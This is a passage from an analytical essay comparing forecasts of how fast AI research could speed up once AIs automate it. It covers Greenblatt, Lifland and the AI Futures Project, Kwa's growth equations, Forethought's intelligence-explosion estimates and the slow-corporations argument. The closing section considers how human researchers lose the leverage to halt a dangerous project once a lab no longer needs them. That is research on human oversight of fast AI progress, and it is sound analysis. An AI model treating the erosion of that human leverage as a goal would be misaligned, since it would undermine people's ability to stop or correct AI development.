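| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Parity, if before 2035 | AI beats top experts | Median about 1.75 years |
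| Greenblatt, August 2026 | "Full automation", no threshold given | AI beats all humans on the job | Probably within a year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |

The year in Cotra's forecast ends when people have become a hindrance to AI research. The 1.75 years in Greenblatt's Redwood Research post end when AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work, which may take longer. Cotra and Greenblatt could therefore agree about how fast AI research will change. Greenblatt gives a shorter figure on the Dwarkesh Podcast, but he didn't necessarily expect faster progress by then, because that figure starts from full automation, which comes later than parity and leaves less progress to make.

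Lifland measures takeoff from a point when people still do much of the thinking. The AI Futures Project divides its forecast into three stages, and the first ends with the Automated Coder. During the second, AIs' research taste catches up with the best human researcher's. The third leads to superintelligence, which the project defines as AI that beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin by which those humans beat the median professional. The project's simulations of the third stage alone range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until the lab gets more compute.

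Lifland's odds are also higher than his model's, which are 26% for one year and 43% for three years. He raised them partly because the model leaves out what AI could do for chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

### Passing a removal test does not make a lab faster

In the earlier model, a lab can meet every criterion without speeding up. Suppose the AIs gradually get better at the 10% of the work that people still do, but the researchers keep doing it. The lab's pace stays at 5.26 units of progress a month. The pace the AIs could manage alone rises from 1 unit a month at parity to 3.95 at a 25% removal loss, 5 at a 5% loss and 5.26 when the researchers no longer contribute anything.

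The lab could now gain more from extra AI labour. Suppose new chips or more efficient software give it ten times as much. If the researchers still have to do their 10%, progress rises only to 9.17 units a month, and no amount of AI labour could raise it above 10. If the AIs can do that part as well as the researchers can, and extra AI labour speeds it up in proportion, progress rises to 52.6.

This may help explain why Cotra expects such a short wait between parity and supremacy. At parity, the example lab's AIs do the remaining work nine times more slowly than the researchers, so about nine times as much AI labour would close the gap. At Kwa's growth rates for early 2026, a lab could run 13 times as much AI labour after a year, so the gap would close in about ten months even if the AIs' judgement didn't improve.

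The doubtful step is assuming that a lab can make up for weaker judgement by running more agents. Nine mediocre opinions about a training run are rarely as useful as one good one, and the experiments the extra agents propose would also need chips.

### When automated research speeds itself up

Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. A simplified version of Kwa's equations shows which effect wins:

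S′ = L^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S (software efficiency), C (compute) and β mean the same as before, and S′ is how much S improves in a year. L now covers all research labour, human or AI, and α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

S′/S = L^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

If the number of human researchers and the amount of compute are fixed, only the last factor changes. It falls as S rises, so growth slows.

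If AIs do all the research, labour (L) depends on how many AIs the lab's chips can run, so L is proportional to C × S. The growth rate is then proportional to C^(α + ζ) × S^(α − β). With compute (C) fixed, growth speeds up without limit if α is greater than β. If α is smaller than β, growth still slows, but less than it would with a fixed number of people.

Kwa's model falls between these cases because the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Once AIs do nearly everything, the growth rate is proportional to S^(αv − β), where v is how quickly AI takes over more tasks as it improves. Since v is below 1 in his ranges, the remaining human tasks weaken the feedback even when hardly any are left.

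The parameter values in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* imply an α between about 0.10 and 0.35, while β is between 0.3 and 1. The table shows how the time to double software efficiency changes with each doubling when compute is fixed. The last column uses the highest α and v and the lowest β.

| Who does the research | Middle of Kwa's ranges | Values most favourable to acceleration |
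|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | Each doubling takes 57% longer | 23% longer |
| AIs do nearly all tasks, people the rest | 49% longer | 5% longer |
| AIs do everything | 36% longer | 3% shorter |

Runaway growth occurs in only one of the six cases. It requires an α above 0.3, a β below 0.35, and no tasks left for people. Those values of α and β make up a small part of Kwa's ranges.

In practice compute will not be fixed, so automation can bring a lasting speedup without a runaway. If compute grows at a steady rate and α is below β, the growth rate of software efficiency, S, settles at (α + ζ)/(β − α) times that of compute. With the middle values and compute growing 2.6-fold a year, software efficiency would eventually grow about sevenfold a year, compared with about 3.4-fold if people did all the research and their number doubled every year.

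Kwa did not build his model to forecast takeoff, and he warns that it leaves out superhuman research taste. The equations above count how many AI researchers a lab can run, whereas better taste would get more out of each experiment. The AI Futures Project tested whether improvements in taste alone could keep research accelerating after full automation, with no extra compute or better coding. The answer depends on three estimates:

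- how much more the top researchers get out of an experiment than median ones do;
- how quickly AIs' taste improves as they get more effective compute;
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

With the project's median estimates, each doubling of the research speedup takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings instead get faster in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% of simulations each takes less than 70% as long as the one before. The 38% is best read as a measure of the forecasters' uncertainty about their inputs. Kokotajlo writes that he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates.

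Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson and Daniel Eth, gives a more favourable estimate. They explain the race with a toy example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two papers software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months for it, and progress is slowing. If it takes only three papers, they need six weeks. If each doubling kept taking three-quarters as long as the one before, an infinite number would fit into eight months, though physical limits would end the process first.

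Forethought measures how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. This number must exceed 1 for growth to run away. It equals α/β in the notation above and is about a third in the middle of Kwa's ranges. Forethought estimates that it is between 0.5 and 2 with hardware fixed.

Much of this gap may come from how Forethought and Kwa treat compute. Forethought started from historical estimates, including 1.4 for image recognition, that measured research effort by the number of researchers, although compute was growing in the same years. If compute and the number of researchers grow equally fast and all progress is attributed to the researchers, the equations give (α + ζ)/β, which is also 1.4 with Kwa's middle values. The two sources may therefore agree about past progress but disagree about how much of it a lab could repeat without new chips. Forethought did cut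 its estimate from a range of 1 to 4 for this reason.

A fizzle can still be very fast. If the measure is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, Forethought calculates that AI software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

### The slow corporations argument

The feedback condition determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after research is automated, but not its initial speed. To estimate that speed, Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

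| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Skill | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | All world-class |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |

AutomatedCorp stands for a lab whose AIs think 50 times as fast as people, so it fits 50 years of work into one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of a year or less. He reasons that having more, faster and better staff should help about as much as having fewer, slower and weaker staff hurts, and concludes that AutomatedCorp would make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20.

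The argument depends on gains and losses being roughly symmetrical, and they may not be. Suppose a company spends half of its year thinking and the other half waiting for experiments. If its staff thought 50 times more slowly, a year's work would take over 25 years. If they thought 50 times faster, the work would go only about twice as fast, because the experiments would still take half a year.

Greenblatt considers a similar objection that compares AI research to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin a harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. He doubts that AI labs are at a point where less would hurt so much and more would help so little, since the compute available for research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years and progress continued throughout. He also imagines aliens who have our chips but think 50 times more slowly than we do.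 They could make the same objection and wrongly conclude that researchers as fast as humans would barely help them.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that faster thinking stops being useful at exactly human speed. It is less convincing about the balance between staff and chips, because companies choose how much to spend on each. Greenblatt answers that companies can't hire much faster or better people at any price, so better labour may still add a lot at today's balance. Thought experiments probably can't settle this, but experiments that varied the amount of labour and compute could.

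AutomatedCorp's workforce is also far better than any removal test requires. The slow lab described earlier, whose AIs do all the research at one and a half times the human pace, has a removal loss of zero. So a forecaster shouldn't assume a 20-fold speedup as soon as a lab meets a removal criterion. Greenblatt and Lifland place AutomatedCorp some time after the first full automation, once running the AIs has become cheaper.

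### Compute and data as bottlenecks

On the podcast, Greenblatt says that once AIs roughly match the top human experts at AI research, he expects, at the median, four or five years of AI progress in a single year. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had long doubted this because he expected compute and human expert data to limit progress.

Greenblatt estimates that Claude Mythos took somewhat more than a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. To go from one to the other in a year without many more chips, a lab would have to make up the difference with better algorithms and data. He thinks a model trained today with GPT-3's compute would be somewhat better than GPT-4, about as good as the best model of three years ago. By that estimate, algorithms have supplied only part of the progress since GPT-3, so five years of overall progress would take about eight years' worth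 of algorithmic progress.

Patel asks why so many people failed to build reasoning models in 2022 and succeeded only when they had far more compute, if clever research can replace compute. Greenblatt replies that abundant compute lets researchers succeed despite bugs and badly chosen settings, so better labour could have done the same with less compute. He accepts that AIs are most likely to struggle with the largest experiments, which a lab can run only a few times.

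Training time could also limit progress, because a frontier model can take months to train. Forethought suggests that labs would use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a lab could train in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain for a larger model.

Patel argues that models became good at coding because companies paid human experts to turn their judgement into training data, and that nobody has done this for running a chip factory or persuading a president. Greenblatt points out that labs spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replies that oil is a small share of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. A small share of spending therefore doesn't show that data is unimportant, and the same is true of researchers.

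Greenblatt is more persuasive when he argues that AIs can learn on the job. He estimates that an AI can now learn a large code base in an hour as well as a person would in a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. If that ability keeps improving, an AI might learn to run a factory without having trained on one.

The data objection mainly concerns the milestone at which a forecast ends. AIs might learn to do AI research extremely well from tasks that a computer can score, yet remain poor negotiators for years. A forecast of takeoff in AI research could then be right even if a forecast that ends with AI beating every human expert was wrong.

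Patel thought Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speedup is plausible. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are also running an experiment on the data question. They are training models on the newest data with the best methods from each year since 2019, and on each year's data with the newest methods. The results should help separate the effects of data and algorithms. But they may not show how much of the data's effect came from human experts, because Greenblatt thinks most of the improvement in pretraining data came from learning how to choose and filter it.

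### Whether the loop sustains itself

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree. They ask whether there would be self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is above 1:

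- **The return to research.** They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
- **How much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable.** They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and have almost no direct evidence for this quantity.
- **How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.** They estimate 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

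The second quantity therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

For a rough comparison, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because staff tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one input to research. At 15% per point, research would have become about nine times as productive over the same period.

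Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so a loop that was too weak over those 16 points may not stay too weak. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose". They also wrote that they had no overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck that might stop an acceleration, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid one.

An acceleration could also be temporary. If a lab's code uses its chips at 50% efficiency, AIs can at most double that, however good they are at optimising code. Progress might surge while AIs make such improvements, then slow down when what remains depends on something they can't speed up.

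None of the three quantities measures what would happen if people left. A lab could meet the condition while its researchers were still indispensable, as long as each new model made them productive enough. It's also possible that a lab could dismiss all its researchers without slowing down, even though each improvement was taking longer than the last.

### Choosing where to start the clock

If the question is how long researchers could stop a dangerous project by refusing to work, timing should start when the removal loss becomes small, because the company could then ignore them. How small it must be depends partly on the company's pace. If the company makes five years' progress in one, a 5% loss equals three months of progress at the old pace. In a close race, that might still be enough to make the company listen.

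For a question about speed, such as whether safety testing can keep up with new models, a forecast should not count from the date a lab meets a removal criterion. The example lab ran at 5.26 times its old pace both before and after it met all of these criteria. The forecast should count from the date measured progress reaches a stated multiple of its earlier rate, regardless of who is responsible for it.

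To find out when people stop limiting progress, we need to know what a lab could do with more AI labour and the same number of people. Adequacy comes too early to mark that point if the AIs are still extremely slow at the last few tasks. Zero total contribution is closer, but a shortage of chips can also produce it, so a lab should check whether progress speeds up when it adds agents and experiment compute but no people. By the time it does, the lab may have been running at several times its old pace for years, and its researchers may have little leverage left.
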